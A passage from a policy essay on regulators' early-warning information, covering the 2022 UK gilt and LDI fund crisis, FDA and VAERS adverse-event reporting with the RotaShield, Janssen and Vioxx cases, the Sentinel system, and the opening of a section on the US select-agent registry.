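The pension schemes' own finances were improving, because higher yields shrank their obligations faster than their assets. In the first nine months of 2022, obligations fell by 36 percent and assets by 20 percent, according to *Thirteen days in October* (Hauser, 2022), a speech by the Bank of England official who ran its market operations.

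The schemes had money, but the funds couldn't get it quickly. Pinter and colleagues illustrate this with a scheme that has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. If it could borrow £50 itself, a 20 percent fall in prices would leave it with £120 of gilts against £50 of debt, which is safe. If it instead puts £30 into a fund that borrows £120, the same fall wipes out the fund's £30 of capital, even though the scheme still has £70 elsewhere.

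Pooled funds were the slowest to raise cash because each had to ask many small schemes for it and typically gave them a week or two to pay. Trustees had to approve the payment and often had to sell something first. One trustee firm told the committee that some trustees didn't realise that their LDI fund accepted transactions only once a week, or that the assets they planned to use might be just as slow to sell. The schemes also had limited liability, so they could let a pooled fund fail and lose only what they had put in. By the end of October, pooled funds had sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single client.

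### From 23 September to 14 October 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced the tax cuts known as the "mini-budget". The main account of what followed comes from two letters to Parliament by Jon Cunliffe, then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. The first, dated 5 October, covers the first days (Cunliffe, 2022), and the second, dated 18 October, is the source for the later part of the table (Cunliffe, 2022).

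| Date | Market and warnings | What the Bank did |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 September | Long-term yields rise 0.2 points | Confirms plans to start selling gilts in October |
| Friday 23 September | Yields rise another 0.3 points; LDI managers raise their first concerns | Monitors the market |
| Monday 26 September | 30-year yields rise 0.5 points; managers warn of large forced sales | Says publicly that it is watching closely |
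| Tuesday 27 September | 30-year yields fall 0.2 points, then rise 0.67 points by evening; managers say several funds face collapse | Designs an intervention overnight |
| Wednesday 28 September | 30-year yields fall by more than a point | Offers to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts each weekday until 14 October |
| Wednesday 5 October | Sellers have offered £10.4 billion in six auctions | Has bought £3.7 billion |
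| Monday 10 October | Yields on 30-year index-linked gilts rise 0.63 points | Raises the daily limit to £10 billion and widens its lending to banks |
| Tuesday 11 October | Sellers offer £2.4 billion of index-linked gilts | Buys £1.9 billion of them, its first such purchases |
| Friday 14 October | Last auctions | Ends with £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked ones |

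On Monday evening the managers' warnings implied that funds would have to sell at least £50 billion of gilts in a short time, while investors normally traded about £12 billion of such gilts a day. By Tuesday evening several managers expected that their funds would owe more than they owned and would have to begin winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to the funds would then take the gilts and probably sell them.

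The Bank preferred to lend, because a loan ends on a set date and leaves the borrower with the risk. But the funds needed less debt, and they had little collateral left to offer. The Bank also looked for a private rescue and found none that could work in time. It therefore bought gilts, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses.

The Bank wanted to buy only from investors who had to sell. In each auction it set a secret minimum yield slightly above the market's. If a gilt yielded 4 percent in the market and the Bank's margin was 0.01 percentage points, the Bank accepted only offers above 4.01 percent, so sellers received slightly less than the market price. Sellers who had other options mostly stayed away or had their offers refused. The Bank was ready to buy up to £90 billion over the thirteen days and bought £19.3 billion, three quarters of it in the final week. *Risks from leverage*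 (Breeden, 2022), a speech by the Bank's head of financial stability strategy, says that LDI funds raised more than £40 billion in the meantime.

The Bank had sold all the gilts by 12 January 2023, at a profit of £3.8 billion. Holding them only briefly mattered because the Bank was trying to reduce inflation, and buying bonds can push inflation up. Bank Underground's *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024), a staff study, estimates that if the purchases had been highly persistent, interest rates would have had to be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher to offset the effect.

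### What officials knew beforehand

The Bank had spotted the danger in 2018, when its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, reviewed borrowing by non-banks and called for monitoring of LDI funds. The committee also assessed whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most could meet their margin calls if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point, and officials concluded that the system could cope.

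That exercise tested too small a shock, since yields on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days in 2022. It covered derivatives, but about 80 percent of the margin calls in 2022 came from repo. It also covered large pension schemes, while the worst trouble was in the pooled funds that small schemes used. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, later told MPs that looking at 85 percent of the market had left the other 15 percent "relatively obscure". Cunliffe confirmed that the Bank had not stress-tested the LDI funds themselves, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

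The Pensions Regulator followed up with a survey in 2019, in which 45 percent of schemes said they had increased their leverage over the previous five years. The survey did not become a regular data collection. The regulator told the Work and Pensions Committee that it did not record detailed data on schemes' collateral or leverage. Its annual returns showed how schemes allocated their assets but lacked reliable, current figures on leverage. Borrowing grew after 2019, and Breeden told the committee there was a "complete absence of data on leverage in the sector".

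The Bank did have a great deal of data on the borrowing itself. It received records of sterling repo loans and bond trades, and derivatives data from trade repositories. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023) used these records to reconstruct positions on the eve of the mini-budget. LDI and pension funds owed a net £205 billion in gilt repo, about 60 percent of what non-banks had borrowed that way. More than 70 percent of their borrowing was against index-linked gilts, and about half was against gilts with at least 20 years to run.

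From those figures, an official could have seen that yields mattered enormously to this group, but not which funds were close to failure. The fund that owes £75 and has £25 of its own money might have the same repo records as a fund that owes £75 and has £75 of its own. After a one-point rise in yields, the first has leverage of 16 and the second has leverage of about 2.7. Breeden acknowledged that the Bank's records gave only a partial view, because they did not connect a fund's borrowing to its investments and often covered only the British part of its business.

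Pinter and colleagues later put together a balance sheet for the whole sector, estimating that LDI funds had £300 billion of assets and average leverage of just under 2 on 1 September 2022. An official who saw that average before the crisis would probably have been reassured, because it concealed the weakest pooled funds.

The missing information was spread among several regulators. Most pooled funds were based in Ireland or Luxembourg and regulated there. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority oversaw the managers in London, and the Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes. An arm of the Bank oversaw the banks that lent to the funds, but the Bank did not regulate pension schemes. When an adviser to trustees once asked the Pensions Regulator about instability in inflation-linked markets, the regulator replied that it wrote its guidance on the assumption that the Bank would keep the financial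 system stable. John Ralfe, a pensions consultant, told MPs that "everybody thinks somebody else is lying awake at night worrying about it". The boundary problem therefore lay between regulators, whereas Archegos was outside the main American reporting rules altogether.

Outsiders had also warned about the risk. In 2017 the retailer Next told the Bank's regional staff that higher rates could force LDI funds to sell, though it thought the risk fairly low. In June 2022 two academics, Con Keating and Iain Clacher, publicly asked whether rising rates would cause a major pension fund failure. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee concluded that regulators had not focused enough on the dangers of borrowing, according to UK Parliament's *Leveraged LDI strategies worsened September 2022 financial turmoil says Lords Committee* (2023).

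The best chance to act earlier was probably in the summer of 2022. As the yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 1.2 percent at the start of the year, funds were using up their cash buffers. With a monthly report of each fund's buffer, regulators would have seen this while the market was still fairly calm and could have told the weakest funds to raise money. It is less certain that they would have done so. The Pensions Regulator could only give trustees guidance, and the Bank would have had to persuade regulators in Dublin and Luxembourg. But those regulators set expectations for the funds' buffers two months after the crisis, so they apparently had enough authority.

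### What set the timing and the size

Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, a Bank article by staff, explain what information went into each part of the intervention:

| Decision | Main basis |
|---|---|
| When to start | Calls with market participants, together with prices and judgement |
| End date of 14 October | Managers' accounts of how much they had to do and how fast they could do it |
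| Daily limit of £5 billion, later £10 billion | Calls and data on likely sales |
| Which gilts to buy | Repo records of the gilts that funds had pledged, with calls and live prices |
| How much to buy in the end | Offers from sellers, subject to the Bank's minimum yield |

The calls were most useful for showing when funds would fail. Hauser recalls that the Bank heard from LDI managers "first quietly, and then with increasing volume", and the decisive message came on Tuesday evening, when they said funds would begin to collapse the next morning. No existing report contained that information. A return covering August would have been useless by then, and even the daily repo records did not show when a fund would run out of its own money.

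Better data might have let officials intervene a day or two earlier. If they had known on Friday the yield at which each pooled fund would fail, they could have seen that another half-point rise would be dangerous. They might still have waited. Pinter and colleagues estimate that forced selling caused about half of the fall in gilt prices and that the mini-budget probably caused the rest. If the Bank of England had bought gilts on the first afternoon, it could easily have seemed to be protecting the government from investors' reaction to the mini-budget. On Tuesday morning yields fell and fund managers said they might be able to sell in a more orderly way, so waiting looked sensible for a few hours.

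Preparation probably did more than data to speed up the Bank's response. After the turmoil of March 2020, central banks began working on ways to buy bonds briefly to repair a market without loosening monetary policy. Hauser helped lead an international group that published a set of designs in May 2022, and by that autumn Bank staff had an advanced plan of their own. Without this work, staff probably could not have designed the auctions overnight.

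The weakness of relying on calls is that the callers wanted help. Cunliffe said the £50 billion estimate came from taking the managers' reports "at face value". Henning and colleagues find that LDI and pension funds sold a net £6 billion of gilts between the mini-budget and the start of the Bank's purchases, and £37 billion over the purchase period. These lower figures don't prove the managers exaggerated, because the Bank's announcement pushed yields down and gave the funds time to raise cash, which reduced what they had to sell. But some industry experts disputed at the time that the danger was so severe.

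The managers also didn't know how much cash their clients would send, so they often revised their planned sales, and many became sure of their needs only in the week of 10 October. The auctions partly made up for this. Managers could overstate their problems on the phone without losing anything, but to sell to the Bank they had to accept a poor price. The Bank could therefore offer a large sum without knowing the right amount.

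With index-linked gilts, by contrast, the Bank had useful data before it was able to act on it. Its repo records showed that these gilts made up most of the funds' collateral, so the funds were most likely to sell them, and they did make up about 80 percent of sales up to 10 October. But the Bank at first bought only conventional gilts. It had never bought index-linked ones, had no systems for doing so, and found them hard to price. It hoped that dealers would buy index-linked gilts from the funds and sell conventional gilts to the Bank. That worked until the dealers could not take on any more, and by 10 October there were almost no buyers left.

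Data thus helped officials choose what to buy, but there is little sign that it led them to intervene sooner. As with LTCM in 1998, they learned of the trouble through conversations. This worked partly because the industry was so concentrated. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) studied individual trades, and according to Central Banking's article on it, *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*, three firms made 70 percent of the sector's gilt sales. Officials could learn most of what they needed from a few managers who were eager to talk. Reports are more useful in a case like Archegos, which was also concentrated but misled its own banks and would hardly have called a regulator.

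### The new resilience standard

The regulators' main response was to require bigger buffers. On 30 November 2022 the Irish and Luxembourg regulators said the funds could now withstand a rise in yields of 3 to 4 percentage points and should not reduce that protection. In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended, as a lasting minimum, that funds be able to survive a rise of about 2.5 percentage points, with a further margin for ordinary daily movements. It also said schemes should be able to deliver new collateral within five days, and those that can't should hold more in advance.

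For the fund with £100 of gilts and a duration of 20, a 2.5-point rise would cost roughly £50. The fund would need about £50 of its own money or other assets that it could use at once, so if it relied on its own money alone, its leverage could not exceed 2. A further point for daily movements would bring the requirement to £70 and the leverage to about 1.4. (The true losses would be somewhat smaller, because a bond's price falls more slowly as its yield rises.)

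A scheme that keeps more money in its LDI fund to meet the new standard has less in shares and may take longer to close a deficit. This matters less than it once did, because higher yields had left 87 percent of schemes in surplus by April 2023. Pinter and colleagues object that leverage was not the central problem, because the schemes could easily have covered the funds' debts. They think it would be better to let money move faster between schemes and funds, though they accept that such changes take time and that other measures help meanwhile.

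A buffer has a large advantage over a report because it protects a fund even when officials aren't watching, but someone has to check that the fund still has it. Breeden notes in *The building blocks of resilience* that the Financial Policy Committee has no direct responsibility for LDI funds, so it recommended that the Pensions Regulator set the standard. The regulator's chief executive, Charles Counsell, told MPs that it did not have detailed enough information to tell whether all schemes were following its guidance. Asked in effect whether it could see all the funds it needed to, he answered, "Honestly, no, not at the moment."

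In January 2023 the regulator was considering an event report, which a scheme would file if its buffer fell below the minimum. The regulator warned that its systems, which were built around annual returns, might need an overhaul. Breeden said such a report would have to come early enough to act on. Since a fund could go from healthy to insolvent in three trading days in 2022, the trigger would have to be well above the point of danger. The Work and Pensions Committee also wanted regular reports from trustees, and asked the government and the regulator to explain by October 2023 how they would monitor the buffers.

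### The system-wide scenario and later gilt stress

Even complete records of positions would not show what firms plan to do in a crisis, or whether their plans are compatible. The Bank ran its system-wide exploratory scenario, which the law firm Gateley (2023) described as forthcoming that June, to try to find out. It described a hypothetical market shock lasting ten business days to about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, and asked each how it would respond.

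In the results, published in November 2024, the gilt market kept working throughout the scenario, partly because LDI funds had larger buffers than in 2022. The corporate bond market was more fragile, because many firms planned to sell and few planned to buy. Banks were also less willing to lend through repo than some of their clients had assumed. Data on past trades would not have exposed that mismatch. The exercise depends on firms predicting their own behaviour honestly, and in 2022 LDI managers struggled to predict their sales a few days ahead.

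Two milder market shocks have since tested the larger buffers. In January 2025 the yield on 30-year gilts reached its highest level since 1998, and it jumped again that April after the American tariff announcement. The Bank postponed a planned sale of long-term gilts in April but made no emergency purchases on either occasion. This is only modest evidence that the buffers work, because neither shock came close to the rise of 1.3 percentage points in three trading days that the funds could not withstand in 2022.

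## Finding signals in reports of harm: drugs and vaccines

The Bank of England learned of the gilt crisis from fund managers who telephoned for help. Similarly, doctors, patients and companies send written reports of suspected harm from drugs, vaccines and other products to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA says it receives about 6 million reports a year.

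Anyone can report to the medical systems and read most of the reports, whereas only certain advisers file Form PF and only officials read it. The FDA can also order stronger warnings, restrict who gets a product or stop its sale, so it has far more power over a dangerous drug than the stability council has over a dangerous trade.

### Who reports, and how fast

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a drug maker has 15 calendar days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected. A serious event is a death, an immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, a lasting disability, a birth defect, or something a doctor judges could lead to one of these. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it, or mentions only a milder or vaguer form. For example, if the label warns only of raised liver enzymes, the death of liver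 tissue is unexpected.

The maker sends everything else in periodic reports, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. A maker that doesn't keep records and report can lose its approval to sell the drug.

The 15-day rule produces event reports, like the 72-hour reports in finance, but the clock starts when the company hears of the event, which may be long after the patient fell ill. The company must report the event even if it does not think the drug caused it. It has more discretion over events in its own studies after approval, which it must report quickly to the FDA only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them.

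Doctors and patients don't have to report harm from drugs. If they do, they can tell the FDA or the maker, which must pass the report on to the FDA, according to NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a federal guide for patient groups. The rules for vaccines are stricter. The U.S. Code's *Recording and reporting of information* requires makers, and the doctors and nurses who give vaccines, to report certain events that occur within set times after vaccination. These reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The law makes the reports public, except for details that identify the patient.

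### Comparing shares of reports

The reports don't show how many people took the product or how many suffered harm that nobody reported. The second number is usually large. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, and in the median study 94 percent of side effects had gone unreported. Reporting rates also vary widely by event. In 1995 Rosenthal and Chen estimated that VAERS received reports of roughly two thirds of the polio cases that the oral polio vaccine caused, but of fewer than 1 percent of rashes after the measles vaccine.

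Analysts therefore can't divide reports by users to get a risk. They ask instead whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. The standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the event's share of reports on that drug by its share of reports on all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports naming the event | All reports | Share |
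|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6. If the drug resembled the others, about 5 of its 1,000 reports would mention the event, but 30 do. A widely used rule, which the statistician Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed in 2001, flags a drug when it has at least three reports of the event, a ratio of at least 2, and a value of at least 4 on the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance. The chi-squared value here is about 120, so the drug easily meets all three criteria.

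A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new hazard and calls for investigation but does not prove that the hazard exists. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* quotes a definition from an international medical council, which requires only that the hazard be likely enough "to justify verificatory action".

The calculation never uses the number of patients, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that the drug makes the event six times as likely. If 100,000 people took the drug and doctors reported every case, the 30 reports correspond to a risk of 3 in 10,000. If 10 million people took it and doctors reported one case in ten, the risk is 3 in 100,000, but the ratio is still 6.

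The ratio can also change when the risk stays the same. If the same drug caused fewer headaches and rashes, it might have 500 reports in total instead of 1,000. The 30 reports would then be 6 percent of the total, and the ratio would double to 12 because the drug was safer in other ways. If instead a scandal over some other drug brought in 3,000 extra reports of the event, the share for all other drugs would rise to about 2 percent, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, and the signal would disappear.

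*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* notes that publicity, duplicate reports and the patients' original illnesses also distort the ratio. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* observes that such an estimate reflects the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends checking it against another country's reports. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for an acne drug, applying the ratio and three similar measures to twenty years of American reports and then checking the results in the European database.

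Three products show when reports are enough to make officials act:

| Product | Harm | Approved or authorised | Suspended or withdrawn | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus vaccine (RotaShield) | Blocked bowel in infants | 31 August 1998 | 16 July 1999 | 15 reports and two small studies |
| Janssen Covid-19 vaccine | Brain clots with a low platelet count | 27 February 2021 | 13 April 2021 | 6 reports |
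| Vioxx (painkiller) | Heart attacks and strokes | 20 May 1999 | 30 September 2004 | A clinical trial |

### The rotavirus vaccine, 1998–99

RotaShield was the first vaccine licensed in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but officials put the condition on the label and asked doctors to watch for it.

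By 2 June 1999 VAERS had received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. It had received four after other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Most of the infants in the ten reports had fallen ill after the first dose, and most within a week of a dose. The CDC asked for data from a study already under way at Kaiser Permanente, a health care company in California, started two larger studies and alerted its vaccine advisers on 17 June.

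By early July there were 15 reports, still no more than chance would produce. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, calculated how many cases to expect by chance. New York hospitals had seen 51 cases a year per 100,000 infants before the vaccine existed. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the weeks following those doses add up to about 29,000 years. Roughly 15 infants should therefore have fallen ill in the week after a dose even if the vaccine was harmless. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June.

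A computer that compared the reports with the expected number would therefore have raised no alarm. The CDC's staff reasoned that doctors report only some cases, so the true number was probably well above 15. They also had data from Kaiser and Minnesota. At Kaiser, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this estimate was based on a single case and had a plausible range of 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had five cases among vaccinated infants, all within two weeks of a dose. None of the three sources was conclusive, but all suggested a higher risk after vaccination.

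On 16 July the CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting carried little risk, which must have made the decision easier. The larger studies later found that vaccinated infants were 30 to 37 times as likely as others to develop the condition three to seven days after the first dose. The extra risk was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000. The maker withdrew the vaccine that October, and the CDC's advisers voted to stop recommending it.

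This example passes the strict test. The CDC acted six weeks after the tenth report, before the confirming studies were complete. Kaiser's study, which found one case in the critical week among 16,627 doses, might have taken years to show the same thing on its own.

The database looks much more convincing now than it did in July, when officials had to decide. By the end of 1999 it held 112 reports. Nearly all were about infants vaccinated before the announcement, because the publicity had led people to report older cases. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (Zanardi, Haber and colleagues, 2001) confirmed 98 of the reports. In 60 of those, the infant fell ill within a week of vaccination, compared with 7 to 16 expected by chance.

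It is less clear whether the withdrawal was good for children. Rotavirus then killed about 20 children a year in the United States and about 600,000 worldwide, or very roughly one child in 200. A 1 in 10,000 risk of a treatable bowel condition was too high for American infants. In the poorest countries the vaccine would probably have saved many more children than it harmed, but nobody used it there after the American withdrawal. The next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the US market until 2006, after the makers of the new vaccines had run trials of more than 60,000 infants each to rule out the same harm.

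### The Janssen vaccine pause, April 2021

The FDA authorised Janssen's one-dose Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, after 6.8 million doses, the FDA and the CDC recommended that doctors stop using it while the agencies reviewed six reports. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had developed a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Their symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after the injection, and one woman had died.

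Six clots alone would have been weak evidence. This type of clot occurs in an estimated 0.2 to 1.6 people per 100,000 each year. Observing 6.8 million people for two weeks each gives about 260,000 person-years, so chance alone would produce between half a case and four cases. The low platelet counts made the pattern unmistakable, since a shortage of platelets usually causes bleeding. American officials recognized the combination because European regulators had linked it six days earlier to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way.

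The speed helped patients directly, because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, a blood thinner that could make this condition worse, and the announcement told them to use something else. Officials lifted the pause on 23 April after finding 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million doses. Women under 50 had about seven cases per million doses, and older women about one. Reports can't normally give a rate like that, but CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* notes an exception for Covid-19 vaccines because the government was counting doses.

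Some public health experts argued that the pause would frighten people away from vaccines in the middle of a pandemic. The pause's effect is hard to separate from the general fall in demand that spring. In May 2022 the FDA went further and limited the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one, which supported the first warning.

### Vioxx, 1999–2004

Merck sold Vioxx to people with arthritis as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. About 80 million people took it. A first warning came in March 2000 from a trial of some 8,000 patients, in which 20 patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients from heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true. The FDA and Merck did not add the heart findings to the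 label until April 2002.

The decisive evidence came by luck from another Merck trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon and did have a placebo group. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

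Reports could not have shown this clearly. At the risks found in the trial, a doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would see about one such event every three years, compared with about one every six years without the drug. No doctor could notice that difference, and a heart attack in a 65-year-old arthritis patient can easily be put down to age. But a doctor would remember a healthy baby whose bowel folded in on itself five days after a vaccine.

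The CDC similarly said that VAERS worked for the rotavirus vaccine because the adverse event was distinctive, came soon after vaccination and occurred about once in 10,000 doses. Reports are a poor way to find harm that develops slowly or appears as an increase in a common illness, even when that harm affects far more people, as it did with Vioxx.

The reports therefore explain only part of the delay, since officials had a serious warning from the 2000 trial four and a half years before the withdrawal. At the time, the FDA had no power to order a label change or to require a new trial of a drug already on sale, so it had to negotiate the new label with Merck. Congress gave it both powers in 2007.

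### What happens to most signals

The same 2007 law required the FDA to screen its drug reports every two weeks and to publish a quarterly list of the potential signals it found, as FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains. Congress dropped the two-week interval in 2016 but kept the lists. Financial regulators have no comparable duty to report each quarter which patterns in Form PF worried them and what they did next, which is one reason the form is so hard to judge.

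The lists make it possible to look beyond famous cases. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the medical journal BMJ, followed all 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019:

| Outcome by December 2021 | Signals |
|---|---|
| Listed | 603 |
| Resolved | 413 |
| Resolved with some regulatory action | 322 (78% of those resolved) |
| Change to the drug's label | 319 |
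| Safety warning or other public notice | 59 |
| Resolved with no action | 91 (22% of those resolved) |

(Some signals led to both a label change and a public notice.)

The FDA therefore usually acts on signals, though about 7 percent of those at least three years old were still open. The action is mostly mild: a new line on a label informs doctors but leaves the product on the market, and they may go on prescribing it as before. The study counted how many signals led to action but did not estimate how much later the FDA would have acted if it had relied on journals and trials.

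The researchers then checked whether other evidence supported the FDA's decisions, using signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals, and at least one study agreed with the FDA's decision in 17 of the 57, or 30 percent. However, 70 percent of the publications they found were reports on single patients or small groups, which can't confirm much. The researchers suggest that the FDA may have had evidence it did not publish, or that it may need to investigate signals more thoroughly before it acts. Each explanation could be true for different drugs.

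Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, illustrates the second. A conference presentation for OHDSI (2025), a network of health data researchers, describes its history. The FDA approved the drug in May 2006, and by mid-2007 reports linked it to depression, aggression and suicide. In July 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, its strongest type. But people who quit smoking often become depressed or irritable anyway, and reports can't show whether the drug or quitting was the cause. In 2016 a trial of more than 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric events from Chantix. The FDA removed the warning that December, after more than seven years, and nobody knows how many smokers avoided the drug because of it.

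### Sentinel: searching health records

Records that cover everybody, whether or not anyone suspects a drug, can supply the missing denominators. The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system that uses such records, now called Sentinel. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes how it works.

In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers convert their claims records, which show diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, into a common format. The records stay on each insurer's computers. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's staff send every insurer the same program. Each insurer runs it and returns only summary results, which the staff combine. In April 2024 the system was adding new data on 128.7 million people.

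This avoids a problem that delayed the derivatives repositories, where some countries' laws stopped banks from naming their clients to a foreign database. Sentinel never needs patients' names. As a result, though, it can't easily follow a person from one insurer to another, which is presumably part of why it holds more than 371 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States.

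Sentinel could in principle have detected the heart risk from Vioxx quickly. If its records had covered 100,000 users, one month would have provided about 8,300 years of use. At the rates in the colon trial, that means about 125 heart attacks and strokes, against 65 without the drug. In practice it would have taken longer, because claims arrive late, Merck maintained that the risk began only after 18 months of use, and doctors tended to give Vioxx to people with stomach trouble, who may differ from other patients in other ways. But the task would have been statistical and would not have required a doctor to suspect the drug.

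Sentinel's record so far is useful but modest. From 2022 to 2024 the FDA worked on 86 Sentinel studies. They contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 of them the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. The FDA also used the system to search for unsuspected harms in widely used new drugs. Two searches produced statistically significant alerts, but the FDA dropped both after an initial review.

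So the FDA mostly uses Sentinel to test suspicions that arise elsewhere. Its work on beta-blockers, heart drugs that doctors also give to infants with certain birthmarks, began with one published account of a baby whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low. The FDA used Sentinel to measure how often this happened in children, and then approved a label warning. Officials still rely on reports from individual doctors to learn of harms nobody had thought to look for.

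Sentinel also helps officials to lift restrictions. The FDA used Sentinel data in a review that ended a programme of compulsory blood test records for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, in June 2025. The Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Safety Communications & Labeling Changes* lists a new warning about a rare eye condition for a popular group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and a request to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts.

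Insurance claims show that a patient went to hospital but often omit test results, weight or smoking status, and the FDA has judged Sentinel unable to study many of the risks the agency wanted to examine. The FDA is now adding fuller medical records, using software to extract some of the information from doctors' notes.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent reforms have mostly changed who can see the reports and how soon. On 8 May 2025 the CDC and FDA began publishing second and later reports about the same patient and vaccine. This suddenly enlarged the public files, and the CDC had to explain that the added reports described events already on file. In late August 2025 the FDA started publishing drug reports daily instead of quarterly, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025).

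On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace seven databases covering products from vaccines to pet food. The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the FDA expects to save $120 million over five years. The FDA is right that scattered databases create blind spots, much as listing one borrower under three names does.

The change does not affect the incoming reports, which are the weakest part of the system. Companies' duties are the same as before, as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes, and so are the rules for reporting to VAERS. In *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA official Peter Pitts says the problem with the old systems was that they were built to collect data rather than act on it. He expects artificial intelligence to help by picking out possible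 signals for staff to check, since no human team could read every report.

Pitts is much less happy about publishing raw reports before anyone at the FDA has checked them. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* also found it unclear how the agency would judge the credibility of reports that appear in real time. Fiscus (2026), in *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, expects more claims of vaccine injury because more people will use the new dashboard. Users may also draw the wrong conclusions because the dashboard leaves out much of the detail about each case, though they must click past a notice that its data can't establish how often an event happens. Open data lets outsiders catch what officials miss, but they may also see signals that aren't there. After the 1999 announcement, reports of bowel obstruction rose more than sevenfold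 while no newly vaccinated infant developed the condition, so a chart of reports by date would have wrongly suggested that the danger was growing.

Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wants to reduce under-reporting by automating VAERS, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. plans changes to vaccine injury reporting system*. Researchers told STAT that he exaggerates how much goes unrecorded, though the general idea of improving the system is uncontroversial. Automatic collection would have helped in 1999. Infants had received 1.5 million doses by June, which at one case per 10,000 doses would have caused about 150 cases. Chance would produce about 15 cases in a week, and officials had only 15 reports in all. For a common complaint such as fever or tiredness, the same system would mostly collect coincidences, and staff would have to work out which reports mattered.

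## Registering dangerous materials: the US select-agent programme

Laboratories in the United States must register before they may hold any of more than 60 organisms and poisons, which the law calls select agents and toxins. These materials could kill thousands of people, so officials want to know who has them before anyone is hurt. The FDA, by contrast, learns of a harmful drug only after patients have taken it.

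A registry is a standing list of who holds something and where, so an entry becomes wrong as soon as a laboratory moves its samples without updating it. Form PF gives the size of a fund's positions on a certain date, and a drug maker's 15-day report describes what happened to one patient, so later changes don't make either report wrong. The select-agent registry is also a licence, because its officials can refuse or cancel a registration, and the laboratory then can't legally keep the material.

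### From transfers to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. No law forbade him to own them, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud. The following year Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which required the federal health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer.

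Under the CDC's rule, which took effect in April 1997, a laboratory had to register only if it sent or received a listed agent. A laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to report it unless it transferred some.

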